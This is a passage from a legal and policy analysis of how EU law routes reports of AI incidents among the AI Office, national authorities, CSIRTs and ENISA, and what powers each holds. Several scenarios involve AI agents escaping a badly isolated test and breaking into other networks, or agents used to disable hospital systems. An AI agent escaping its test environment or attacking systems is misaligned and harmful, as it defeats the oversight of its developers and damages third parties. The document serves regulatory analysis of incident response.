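| Information request | A need to assess compliance | None before sending; the reply period starts on the next working day |
| Order to reduce a risk | Consultation of the AI Board, an evaluation and a serious concern | The length of the evaluation, then 10 working days unless urgent |
| Ordinary restriction, withdrawal or recall | A case that the measure is necessary and appropriate | 10 working days |
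| Urgent restriction, withdrawal or recall | The same, plus urgency | None; the hearing comes afterwards |
| Interim measure | Urgency and an apparent infringement | None; the hearing comes afterwards |
| Fine | Preliminary findings and a hearing | 21 days after the findings |

The Commission could therefore lawfully order a model off the market on the day it receives a report. It would have to read the report, judge the evidence sufficient, write down the exact grounds and adopt the decision that same day. The Code of Practice gives providers up to five days to report a cyberattack, so even a same-day order could come five days after the company learned of its model's role.

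### What withdrawal leaves running

Even an immediate order to restrict or withdraw a model would not address many incidents, because such orders only cover supply of the model on the EU market. A company that complies stops offering the model to customers in the EU, but it can still keep the model on its own servers, use it for research and sell it in the United States.

The Commission has even less power over an unreleased research model, because it can't withdraw a model that was never on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes Recital 97 on the research exclusion. The recital also exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

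Even if the Commission had already had its powers and had learned of the July intrusion at Hugging Face while it was happening, immediately ordering OpenAI to withdraw its released models might not have stopped the agent, which was running in OpenAI's own test. Businesses across Europe would also have lost the models inside their products.

A similar problem arises if a provider blocks its European customers. A criminal elsewhere can still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon over the internet.

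Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still. The Chinese company Moonshot released one with 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission could order a provider to take down the download page, but the provider cannot delete copies on other people's computers. CCIA Europe cited this problem to argue against interim measures. It is a good argument against relying on them for open models, but it hardly applies to a model that customers can reach only through the provider's servers.

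A recall could in principle go further than a withdrawal by disabling what customers already have. For a model behind an API, the provider could do that by closing accounts. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, product authorities can also require a company to destroy a dangerous product or otherwise make it inoperable, and in serious cases have third parties restrict access to a website. Article 93 provides no equivalent powers over models. The AI Office may be able to use some of these product powers over chatbots and agents that a model provider itself sells, but they would still be hard to apply to a test agent that nobody has sold.

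An order to reduce a risk looks more promising, because Article 93 does not limit it to supply on the market. For a released model, the Commission could probably use it to require changes inside the company, including stricter isolation during tests. But this order requires a prior evaluation, so it takes much longer than the Commission's fastest compulsory measure, which affects customers.

### Staff and working hours

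The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to The Next Web. They cover the risks of biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Their number is close to the 38 people on the AI safety team and to the "about 35" enforcement staff that Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, mentioned to Soares.

On 18 May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups (Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and Kristian Vigenin) warned the Commission in a letter that the AI Office's resources did not appear "aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The 36-person unit would have 74 people, less than half of the recommended 160,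 if the EU budget funded all 38 extra posts that the Commission has proposed and every one went to the unit. Some would probably go elsewhere, since the Digital Omnibus also gave the office many AI systems to supervise.

The Commission has announced no cover for nights or weekends, and the working-day rule for deadlines suggests a procedure built around office hours. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees once holidays are included. Two desks would take more than a quarter of the 36-person unit. An on-call rota would take much less staff time, and even the present unit could manage one. Hiring alone wouldn't be enough, because the person on call would also need a quick way to reach someone who can adopt an urgent decision.

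Some of the AI Office's supporters think this concern with emergencies is misplaced and that the office should use its existing powers early and firmly. Researchers and civil-society groups asked the Commission to do so in an open letter before August. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years", and that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models before a major incident happens. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told The Next Web that companies should prevent harm and not merely correct it afterwards.

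Christoph supports this approach with the example of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, then against others including TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. The equivalent for AI would be to send routine information requests to every signatory of the Code of Practice, without waiting for something to go wrong.

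This is a strong case for prevention. An agent that escapes from a badly isolated test has exploited a weakness that an inspection could have found months earlier, and the Commission needs no new law to start inspecting. Christoph acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because the team behind the platform law was larger and had years of experience from competition cases. Some incidents would also happen despite frequent inspections, and the AI Office would have to respond to them with the same slow tools.

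The Commission could still help with those incidents by using its powers early to prepare the provider. It could seek a binding commitment from the provider to keep engineers on call who can stop any test within minutes, and it could check in an evaluation that they can do this. During an incident, the provider would still be the one to stop the agent.

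## Whether reports reach national AI authorities, and what those authorities can do

Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or medical devices. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the provider of such a system reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. National authorities must then notify the Commission "immediately", whether or not they have taken any action.

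The Act contains no matching duty for reports about models. If OpenAI sends the AI Office a serious incident report under Article 55, the office does not have to show it to any national authority, even the one in the country where the harm occurred.

Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* sets out Articles 88 to 94, which govern the Commission's supervision of model providers. None of these articles requires anyone to tell a national authority about an incident, although they would be the natural place for such a duty. They do require the AI Office to inform or consult the AI Board at certain points. Article 55 covers only what the provider sends.

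In July 2026, EU legislators used the Digital Omnibus to add a forwarding duty to the AI Act. Under Article 75(1a) of the final text, the AI Office must "promptly transmit the relevant information" about incidents with the high-risk systems it supervises. The legislators added no similar duty for models, which makes it harder to read an unwritten one into the Act.

A national authority could still invoke the principle of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, under which the EU and its member states must assist each other. This gives the authority a decent argument that the AI Office should answer a specific question about an incident in its own country. But the principle is too general to establish which reports an official should send, to whom or by when.

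The Act does provide several narrower routes between the two levels.

| Route | Trigger | Time limit | Does it carry a model incident report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider to national authority (Article 55) | The provider considers it appropriate | Without undue delay | Yes |
| System provider to national authority, then to the Commission (Article 73) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days, then immediately | No |
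| AI Office to the authority in the provider's country (Article 75(1a)) | Serious incident with a high-risk system that the office supervises | Promptly | No |
| AI Office to the authority for the affected market (Article 75(1d)) | Plan to restrict, withdraw or recall a system | Before the decision | No |
| AI Office to an authority that asks (Article 75(3)) | Investigation of a high-risk system stalls for lack of information about the model | 30 days | Possibly, in part |
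| AI Office to a national contact point (Article 75(2a)) | Request about a suspected breach involving a system that the office supervises | 4 months | Possibly, without confidential details |
| National authority to the Commission (Article 88(2)) | The authority needs the Commission to act on a model | None | No |
| AI Office to the AI Board (Articles 90(2) and 92(1)) | An evaluation or another formal step | Before an evaluation; otherwise none | Only news of the step |

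### The forwarding duty for systems

Even for systems, the forwarding duty can send the information to the wrong country, because the AI Office must inform the authority where the provider or its legal representative is situated rather than where the incident happened. Suppose an American company with a representative in Dublin sells a hiring tool built on its own model, and the tool illegally rejects older applicants in Porto. The company would ordinarily report to Portugal under Article 73, but under Article 75(1a) it reports to the AI Office, which informs Ireland.

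The AI Office would inform Portugal if it planned to ban or recall the tool there. If the company quietly fixed the tool, the Portuguese AI authority might never hear of the incident. A Portuguese equality body might still hear of it, because most of Article 73 also applies to these reports, including the rule that the recipient informs national bodies protecting fundamental rights.

This duty probably has no practical effect yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 73 itself, but a duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has little to apply to before those dates. Nor does the requirement that national authorities must send reports to the Commission.

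### Asking the AI Office

Under Article 75(3), a national authority can ask the AI Office for information about a model only if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without that information and has failed to get it despite making "all appropriate efforts". The AI Office then has at most 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies with the Act.

That could include part of an incident report. If a model's provider had told the AI Office that the model sometimes invents drug doses, an authority investigating a medical assistant built on that model would have a good case for seeing that part of the report. But the authority must already have an investigation under way, and it is unlikely to ask for a report it doesn't know exists.

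Article 88(2) lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's tasks. The Commission has no deadline for answering and no duty to explain a refusal.

Article 75(2a), which the Omnibus added, requires the AI Office to answer authorities' requests about systems within four months. The authority must have well-founded reasons to suspect a breach and must send its request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office must reply that it intends to act or explain why it won't. If it acts, it must also report major developments, such as a fine or a withdrawal, without disclosing confidential information. Four months is too long to help during an incident, but because a reply is guaranteed, an authority worried about ChatGPT would do better to frame its request around the chatbot than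 around the model inside it.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities, may have another way to get the reports. Article 77 used to give them access only to documents about certain high-risk systems. The Omnibus removed that limit, and they can now request information from "the relevant market surveillance authority" when they need it for their work. The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for ChatGPT, so a data protection authority investigating a leak of users' conversations could argue that the office must share what it knows. The wording would also allow the office to answer that Article 77 doesn't apply, because it received the incident report as the supervisor of the model.

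### What the AI Board hears

The AI Board is the only place where every member state has a seat, so it seems the obvious way to inform them all. Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult the Board before evaluating a model, and Article 90(2) requires it to inform the Board of any measure under Articles 91 to 94, which would include a formal request for information.

That second rule appears in the article on alerts from the scientific panel, so it may apply only when such an alert has started the case. If so, in other cases the Commission could send a company questions about an incident without telling the Board, whereas on a broader reading the Board would learn of every formal step against a model provider.

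On either reading, the Board learns of the AI Office's action, but the office does not have to attach the incident report. If the office handles an incident through informal talks with the provider, it does not have to notify the Board.

News that does reach the Board may also fail to reach the relevant market surveillance authority. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries are implementing the Act, lists who attended a Board meeting in September 2024 for several countries that had not yet named an authority. Bulgaria, Estonia and Greece were among them, and each was represented by a ministry. A ministry can pass a message to its country's market surveillance authority, but it needs to know that the message matters, and some countries do not have an authority yet. The European Commission also describes the Board as the framework in which market surveillance authorities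 meet and cooperate. Regular meetings work well for sharing lessons from past incidents but are less useful for an urgent warning.

### The alert system for dangerous products

The EU already has a rapid alert system for dangerous products, called Safety Gate. When a national authority orders the recall of an overheating phone charger, for example, it can notify the Commission, which passes the notice to the other member states. Article 73 of the AI Act refers to the provision of the Market Surveillance Regulation that governs these notices, so authorities can also use Safety Gate for AI systems.

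A Safety Gate alert about a model incident has to start with a national authority, which must already know about the danger. Nothing in Articles 88 to 94 requires the AI Office to put a model report into Safety Gate. For systems, a recital of the Omnibus gives the office all the "powers and responsibilities" of a market surveillance authority, which might include sending these alerts. But the corresponding article, 75a, lists the provisions of the Market Surveillance Regulation that apply to the office and omits the one on alerts.

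### Confidentiality and warnings

An official who preferred not to share a report would probably cite Article 78, which requires the Commission, the market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security.

But Article 78(4), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, preserves the authorities' "rights or obligations" concerning "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings", including across borders. The AI Office therefore cannot treat confidentiality as a general ban on telling national authorities about an incident.

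This paragraph is better read as allowing the AI Office to share reports with national authorities. Article 78(3) assumes that national authorities and the Commission exchange information in confidence, and Article 78 binds the recipient as well as the sender, so a report that the AI Office sends to authorities in Lisbon in confidence remains confidential there. On a stricter reading, the paragraph only preserves rights that exist elsewhere, and the office still needs another provision that allows it to share. The paragraph does not require sharing under either reading.

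Article 78(5) explicitly lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have agreed to protect it and the relevant international agreements allow it. The office therefore has clearer permission to inform a regulator outside the EU than to inform a member state, which is almost certainly an accident of drafting.

The AI Office has good reasons to forward less than the full report. A root cause analysis could show an attacker how to get past a model's safeguards, and storing the report in more offices gives attackers more places to steal it from.

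A warning needs much less detail. The AI Office could tell all 27 countries that agents using a certain model have deleted customers' backups, and that businesses should remove the agents' access to backups. The warning would reveal little that a company could call a trade secret, and national authorities could act on it at once.

### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

A national authority's power to act on such a warning depends on who built the system. Before the Omnibus, Article 75 allowed the AI Office to supervise a system whose provider had also developed the model. The Omnibus made that power exclusive and extended it to corporate groups and the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

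The Omnibus also removed some systems from the AI Office's authority, such as those in critical infrastructure and medical devices. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes the reform as setting limits on the office's powers. However, the office no longer shares authority over the providers of the systems it kept.

National authorities now assist the AI Office with the systems it kept. They can carry out inspections on its behalf and must help if a company obstructs its inspectors. The authority in the provider's country also receives notice of each inspection and a copy of each request for information. That authority would therefore receive a copy if the office asked OpenAI about ChatGPT under these rules, but no national authority has to receive one if the office asks about the GPT model under Article 91.

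The detailed procedure for these cases was still in draft in November 2026, when Uuk and Andrš commented on it in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. They broadly supported the draft's rules on access to case files but wanted better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Such protection could matter to a business customer that reports an incident its supplier would rather keep quiet.

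### What a national authority could do if it knew

No national AI authority supervises OpenAI's models or its test systems. If a test agent escaped from OpenAI today and broke into another company's network, none of these authorities could order OpenAI to stop the agent, even if all 27 EU countries learned of the incident on the first night.

National authorities have powers over products that other companies have built on the model. Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can set a deadline of up to 15 working days. In an urgent case, the authority could allow one day and hear the company afterwards.

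If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban the system from its national market and must notify the Commission and the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take similar measures. If someone objects, the Commission has up to six months from the original notice to decide. A ban that takes effect quickly in one country can therefore take months to extend to the others.

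Article 79 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to property alone. So an AI agent that destroyed a company's files could cause a serious incident under Article 3(49) without clearly presenting a "risk" under Article 79.

An order under Article 79 also requires a breach of the Act, and few of the Act's duties apply to an ordinary assistant. Article 82 allows orders against dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but only if the Act classes them as high-risk. Until the high-risk rules apply, an authority would mostly have to rely on the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules.

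The Market Surveillance Regulation partly fills this gap. It requires authorities to have products that present a serious risk withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the danger, even without a breach. An authority can also order a company to warn its users, which may be the most useful quick step when thousands of people already have the product. For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If a provider takes the full two days allowed to report an infrastructure failure, those measures could come nine days after the provider learned of the problem.

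National authorities also supervise the businesses that use AI systems, even where the AI Office supervises the provider. If ChatGPT were giving a Belgian hospital's patients dangerous advice, the Belgian authority could not order OpenAI to change it, but it could probably require the hospital to stop using it for that purpose. This would contain the harm at the hospital while the AI Office dealt with OpenAI. The same power would not help the victim of an intrusion by someone else's AI agent, because the victim isn't using the system and so can't stop the harm by ceasing to use it.

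The best reason to forward a report about a model to national authorities is to protect customers of other products built on it. If a travel company's assistant starts leaking passport numbers because of a fault in the model, an insurance assistant in Spain that uses the same model may have the same fault. The Spanish authority can inspect the insurer's product and order changes to it, but without a warning from the AI Office, it may not learn of the fault until the same harm happens in Spain.

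### How many authorities exist

Many countries were late in designating the authorities that would receive these warnings. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine of the 27 member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. These were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

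The number was probably higher by December. The lower house of Poland's parliament passed its law in June, and Germany's government had sent parliament a bill that would appoint the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator. Before that bill became law, the regulator already described itself as Germany's sole point of contact for the Commission. So a country without a complete set of authorities can still have a contact point for the Commission, though that office may lack the power to issue orders.

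By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the member states complied with their duty to notify the Commission of their authorities. Much of this large difference is probably due to what each source counts. Article 74 makes existing product-safety offices responsible for AI in the products they already supervise, so a country can have dozens of authorities for toys, lifts and medical devices and still have none responsible for AI assistants.

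Having many national authorities makes it harder for a provider or the AI Office to get a warning to the right one. Ireland has designated 15 market surveillance authorities, and the Dutch government has proposed ten. A warning can go to the single point of contact, but someone there still has to recognise that it is urgent and forward it to the authority that can act.

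## Whether reports reach ENISA and the national cyber response teams, and what those can do

Neither the AI Act's rules on model providers nor Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice requires serious incident reports to be sent to ENISA or to a CSIRT. Article 67 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives ENISA a permanent seat on a forum that advises the Commission and the AI Board, but this does not entitle it to see companies' incident reports. Recital 78 encourages the Commission to cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI systems, in terms too general to oblige the AI Office to send it a report.

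ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, including the department's cybersecurity unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Anthropic has also offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. But the AI Office and ENISA do not appear to have published any agreement on sharing incident reports. They may have an internal one, and officials can contact each other informally, but an outsider can't tell whether or how soon ENISA would learn of an incident.

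The fullest public account of their joint plans is the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* of 7 July 2026. Under the plan, ENISA helps write guidance on who should get access to AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. It also builds a platform with the Commission's Joint Research Centre to test how well such models defend networks, and advises organisations on AI-powered attacks. National cyber authorities should check how well critical infrastructure is prepared, together with the AI Board where appropriate.

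These measures are all preparation, and the plan's chapters on evaluation, preparedness and European AI development contain no step for passing an incident report from the AI Office to ENISA. Under the closest item, ENISA "should explore ways" to help AI providers share threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods. A provider that caught a customer using its agent to break into computer systems would have such information. But the item has no deadline, and exploring ways to help is a weak commitment.

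Confidentiality would not prevent the AI Office from warning CSIRTs, for the same reasons it does not prevent the office from warning national AI authorities. Sending CSIRTs a full report is harder to justify, because the duty of confidentiality in Article 78 of the AI Act binds those involved in applying the Act, and CSIRTs are not obviously among them. However, CSIRTs have their own duty of confidentiality under NIS2, which should reassure the office.

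For now, ENISA and the CSIRTs get most of their information under two other laws.

### What NIS2 requires of the organisation under attack

The EU's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health and digital infrastructure. It applies mainly to those with about 50 or more employees, but also to some smaller ones whose failure would be especially damaging. Large organisations in the most critical sectors, such as big hospitals, count as "essential" and most others as "important". Each member state must put the directive into national law and may set stricter rules.

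Under NIS2, an organisation must report a "significant" incident, meaning one that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to its services, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. This threshold is lower than the AI Act's in two ways. It includes incidents that could cause such harm, while the AI Act covers only harm that has happened. The disruption also doesn't have to be permanent. A hospital that lost its laboratory system for two days and then restored it would have to report under NIS2, but the outage wouldn't meet the AI Act's provision on critical infrastructure, which requires "serious and irreversible" disruption.

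The report goes to the national CSIRT or, in some countries, to the NIS2 authority, which must forward it to the CSIRT on receipt. The organisation reports in stages:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning. Where applicable, this indicates whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces of the intruder.
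3. If the CSIRT asks for an interim update, the organisation provides one.
4. Within a month of the notification, it sends a final report that includes the likely root cause. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report follows within a month of dealing with the incident.

None of these stages includes a question about AI. A hospital might name an AI agent as the root cause a month later, if it has found out by then. But a victim typically sees stolen passwords and strange traffic, and cannot easily tell which company's model is causing them. The AI provider's report to the AI Office may omit the country where the harm occurred, and the hospital's report may omit the model, so even an official who had both reports might not realise that they describe the same attack.

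NIS2 gives the affected organisation a right to a response, which the AI Act does not give providers. The CSIRT must respond without undue delay, "where possible within 24 hours" of the early warning, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on how to limit the damage. It must also provide extra technical support on request.

The national body that received the report must inform the other affected member states and ENISA without undue delay where appropriate, particularly when the incident concerns two or more member states. ENISA learns of the remaining incidents from anonymised national summaries every three months. The CSIRTs also exchange information in their own network. ENISA provides the network's secretariat, and the Commission attends as an observer.

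NIS2 does not require anyone to tell the AI Office about incidents. The omission can't have been deliberate, because the directive predates the AI Act. NIS2 does include duties to inform other regulators, including data protection authorities and the authorities responsible for critical infrastructure. EU legislators could have added a similar duty for AI incidents when they adopted the AI Act in 2024.

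### Whether NIS2 covers the AI company

NIS2's list of sectors doesn't include AI developers, but it does include cloud computing providers, and a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic might be covered as one. NIS2 defines a cloud service as one that enables "on-demand administration and broad remote access" to a shared and flexible pool of computing resources. A hosted model fits part of this definition, since thousands of customers reach the same pool of processors over the internet. However, most of them only send and receive text, and don't administer computing resources as a company does when it rents servers.

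The best argument that NIS2 covers hosted models is in recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, where the legislators describe NIS2 as applying to Software as a Service, meaning programs that customers use over the internet without installing them. ChatGPT fits that description well. A recital in one law can't settle a definition in another, but an AI company would be unwise to assume that it is outside NIS2. NIS2 certainly covers parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because all three run large cloud businesses.

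The classification may make less difference to reporting because even a cloud provider only has to report incidents with a significant impact on "the provision of their services". If a customer's agent breaks into a hospital, the AI company's own service may keep running normally, so arguably only the hospital has had a significant incident. The duty applies much more clearly when an attack takes the AI company's own service offline.

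Article 30 of NIS2 also lets any organisation, including an AI company that the directive doesn't cover, voluntarily tell a CSIRT about significant incidents, threats and near misses. Reporting can't create new duties for the organisation, although the CSIRT may deal with mandatory reports first. An AI company that had just discovered a customer breaking into other organisations' systems could alert the CSIRTs in the affected countries that same day. This is probably the fastest lawful way for the company to reach the people helping the victims.

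### Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", such as smart locks, laptops and phone apps. Most of its rules start to apply in December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using, and severe incidents affecting a product's security. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that these duties also cover products sold before December 2027.

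As under NIS2, an early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notice for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the CSIRT can inform them.

Manufacturers file their reports on a platform that ENISA runs. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* records an upgrade on 4 November, less than two months after reporting became mandatory. Each report goes to the coordinating CSIRT in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and ENISA can normally read it at the same time. The CSIRT must then pass it without delay to its counterparts in every country where the manufacturer says the product is available.

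A CSIRT may delay this step for justified security reasons, for example if sharing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The European Commission specified the conditions for such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act*. The CSIRT must immediately tell ENISA that it is withholding the report, explain why and indicate when it will send it. In rarer cases, such as a flaw that attackers have used in only one country, ENISA itself at first receives only general information. If ENISA sees a systemic risk to the EU's internal market, it must recommend that the CSIRT share the full report.

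This rule for passing reports on specifies who sends a report, who receives it, how quickly, and who must be told of any delay. It also addresses the concern that sharing a sensitive report could help attackers. The AI Act has no rule this complete for reports about models.

### Which AI products count

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that a user downloads or installs. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) gives a mobile app from an app store as an example. When software runs remotely and the user "merely" accesses it, that access does not make it a product, according to July 2026 Commission guidance quoted by Lewis Silkin. The ChatGPT app on a phone is therefore covered as a product, while ChatGPT in a web browser generally isn't.

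It is harder to tell whether the law covers the model behind the app. The law treats the manufacturer's own remote data processing as part of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The example in Recital 11 is a mobile app that needs an interface or database from its manufacturer's service. A chatbot app can do very little without the model on the company's servers, so the model appears to be part of the product when it answers the app's users. The same model appears to fall outside the law when it answers another company's program. If an independent developer builds an app on OpenAI's model, the model is probably not part of that app, because the law excludes cloud services that someone else designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

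Model weights that anyone can download are also hard to classify. The law defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers, though they usually come with code that runs them. Many open-weight models may be outside the law anyway. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free and open-source software does not legally count as being on the market if its publisher supplies it for free and does not make money from it in other ways. Orrick also reports that the Commission may later issue guidance on how this law and the AI Act apply together. The Commission's FAQs have entries on how the law relates to rules for aircraft, ships' equipment, machinery and health data, but none on the AI Act.

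Even for a chatbot app that counts as a product, the manufacturer must report only threats to the product's own security. An incident is severe if it weakens the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems. Stealing conversations from the app causes such an incident. But if a customer uses an agent to attack a hospital, the AI company may have no duty to report, because its product's own data may have stayed safe and the hospital isn't a user of the product. The maker of the hospital's software is much more likely to have a duty to report, because the agent probably got in through a flaw in that software.

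### Which country deals with an American company

Unlike the AI Act's rules on models, the two cybersecurity laws each assign a company to one member state, but they use different tests to decide which one.

Under NIS2, most organisations fall under the country where they are established, so a hospital reports in its own country. A cloud provider falls under the country where it makes most of its decisions about managing cybersecurity risk. If it makes those decisions outside the EU, it falls under the EU country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, if that isn't clear, the one where it has the most employees. A cloud provider with no office in the EU must appoint a representative in an EU country where it offers services, and it then falls under that country. If it appoints nobody, any EU country where it offers services can take legal action against it.

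The Cyber Resilience Act also starts with the country where the company makes decisions about its products' cybersecurity, but then goes straight to the country where it has the most employees. If a manufacturer has no main establishment in the EU, its report goes to the country of the authorised representative that acts for most of its products. If it has no such representative, the report goes to the country of its main importer, failing that its main distributor, and failing that to the country where most of its users are.

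Suppose an American AI company makes all its security decisions in San Francisco and has 300 employees in Dublin and 40 in Paris. If the company counts as a cloud provider, France is responsible for it under NIS2 because its only European security team is in Paris. Its reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go to Ireland because it has more employees there. Its serious incident reports under the AI Act go to the AI Office in Brussels. If someone used its model to attack a Polish power company, the victim would report in Poland. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for some of these reports, but companies still have to work out the right recipient under each law.

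The Polish authority could ask its French counterpart to act against the AI company. Under NIS2, the French authority could refuse only on limited grounds, such as if it lacked the competence to help or if the request was disproportionate to its supervisory tasks. But it would have no fixed deadline for acting.

### Who can help and who can give orders

CSIRTs come closer to having operational power than anyone at the AI Office. NIS2 requires them to be reachable at all times, with enough staff to keep their services continuously available, whereas the Commission has announced no night or weekend cover for AI incidents. CSIRTs warn other organisations about threats, "if possible in near real-time". At an organisation's request, they can help monitor its network during an attack and scan its systems for serious flaws. They also analyse the traces an intruder leaves and help victims respond.

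Most of what a CSIRT can do depends on the victim's cooperation. Without a request, it may scan only publicly accessible systems, and it must not disrupt them. It can tell a hospital's technicians which machines to disconnect and help them do it, but NIS2 gives it no authority to disconnect the machines against the hospital's will. Under the directive, a CSIRT can compel an organisation only to inform the public about an incident, and only after consulting it. National law may give a CSIRT more power, and a country can also place its CSIRT inside the authority that issues orders.

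CSIRTs may work with similar teams outside the EU to exchange information and provide help. When the agent runs on an American company's servers, a call to the American team could be more useful than a formal request to another European authority.

The NIS2 authorities can give binding instructions. For an essential organisation, these can include measures "necessary to prevent or remedy an incident", with a deadline. The authority normally has to share its preliminary findings and hear the organisation first, but it can skip the hearing if that would impede an immediate response. For an important organisation, the directive mentions instructions to correct deficiencies and infringements but not incidents, so the authority's power to intervene during an attack is less clear. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential organisations, and at least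 €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher.

These powers apply only to organisations that NIS2 covers. If an AI agent were attacking a hospital, an authority could order the hospital to isolate its network immediately, but it could not order an AI company outside the directive to stop the agent.

Whether a hosted model is a cloud service would matter most here. A large cloud provider is an essential organisation and must take measures to limit the effects of incidents on its customers "and on other services", which could include a hospital's. The authority in the responsible country could therefore argue that it may instruct the AI company to cut off an agent immediately, without the evaluation that the AI Office needs before it can order a company to reduce a risk. The company would reply that nobody has compromised its network, so there is no incident to remedy. That reply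 is strong if the agent belongs to a paying customer, but weaker if it has broken out of the company's own systems. No regulator appears to have tested this argument.

| Body | What it can do during an incident | Whom it can order to act |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRT | Warn others, monitor and scan networks, analyse evidence, help the victim | Nobody, except that it can require an organisation to inform the public |
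| NIS2 authority | Inspect, demand information, issue instructions, impose fines | Organisations that NIS2 covers, within its jurisdiction |
| ENISA | Share information, support the national teams, recommend the release of a withheld report | Nobody |
| EU-CyCLONe | Build a shared picture of the crisis, propose countermeasures, support political decisions | Nobody |

ENISA receives a great deal of information, but neither NIS2 nor the Cyber Resilience Act gives it the power to make a company or a national team act on it. It runs the reporting platform and the European vulnerability database, and provides the secretariat for both the CSIRTs' network and EU-CyCLONe.

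EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, brings together the national authorities that manage large cyber crises. It deals with "large-scale" incidents, which cause more disruption than one member state can respond to or have a significant impact on at least two. ENISA can give the network reports it has received under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission is usually an observer, but it becomes a full member when a large-scale incident has, or is likely to have, a significant impact on services covered by NIS2. In such a crisis, the Commission, which receives the AI incident reports, is therefore a member alongside the authorities that know about the victims.

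### An attack on two hospitals

Suppose a criminal group tells an AI agent to break into hospitals. The agent runs on an American company's systemic-risk model. It finds a flaw in appointment software that large hospitals in Zagreb, Croatia, and Maribor, Slovenia, use, then disables their laboratory systems.

| Time | What happens | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 03:00 | The Zagreb hospital realises that it has a significant incident | Tuesday, 03:00, to the Croatian CSIRT |
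| Monday, 09:00 | The Maribor hospital realises the same | Tuesday, 09:00, to the Slovenian CSIRT |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | The software company learns that an intruder is using a flaw in its product | Wednesday, 12:00, to its own CSIRT and ENISA |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The AI company discovers what the agent is doing and closes the group's account | Friday or the following Monday, to the AI Office |

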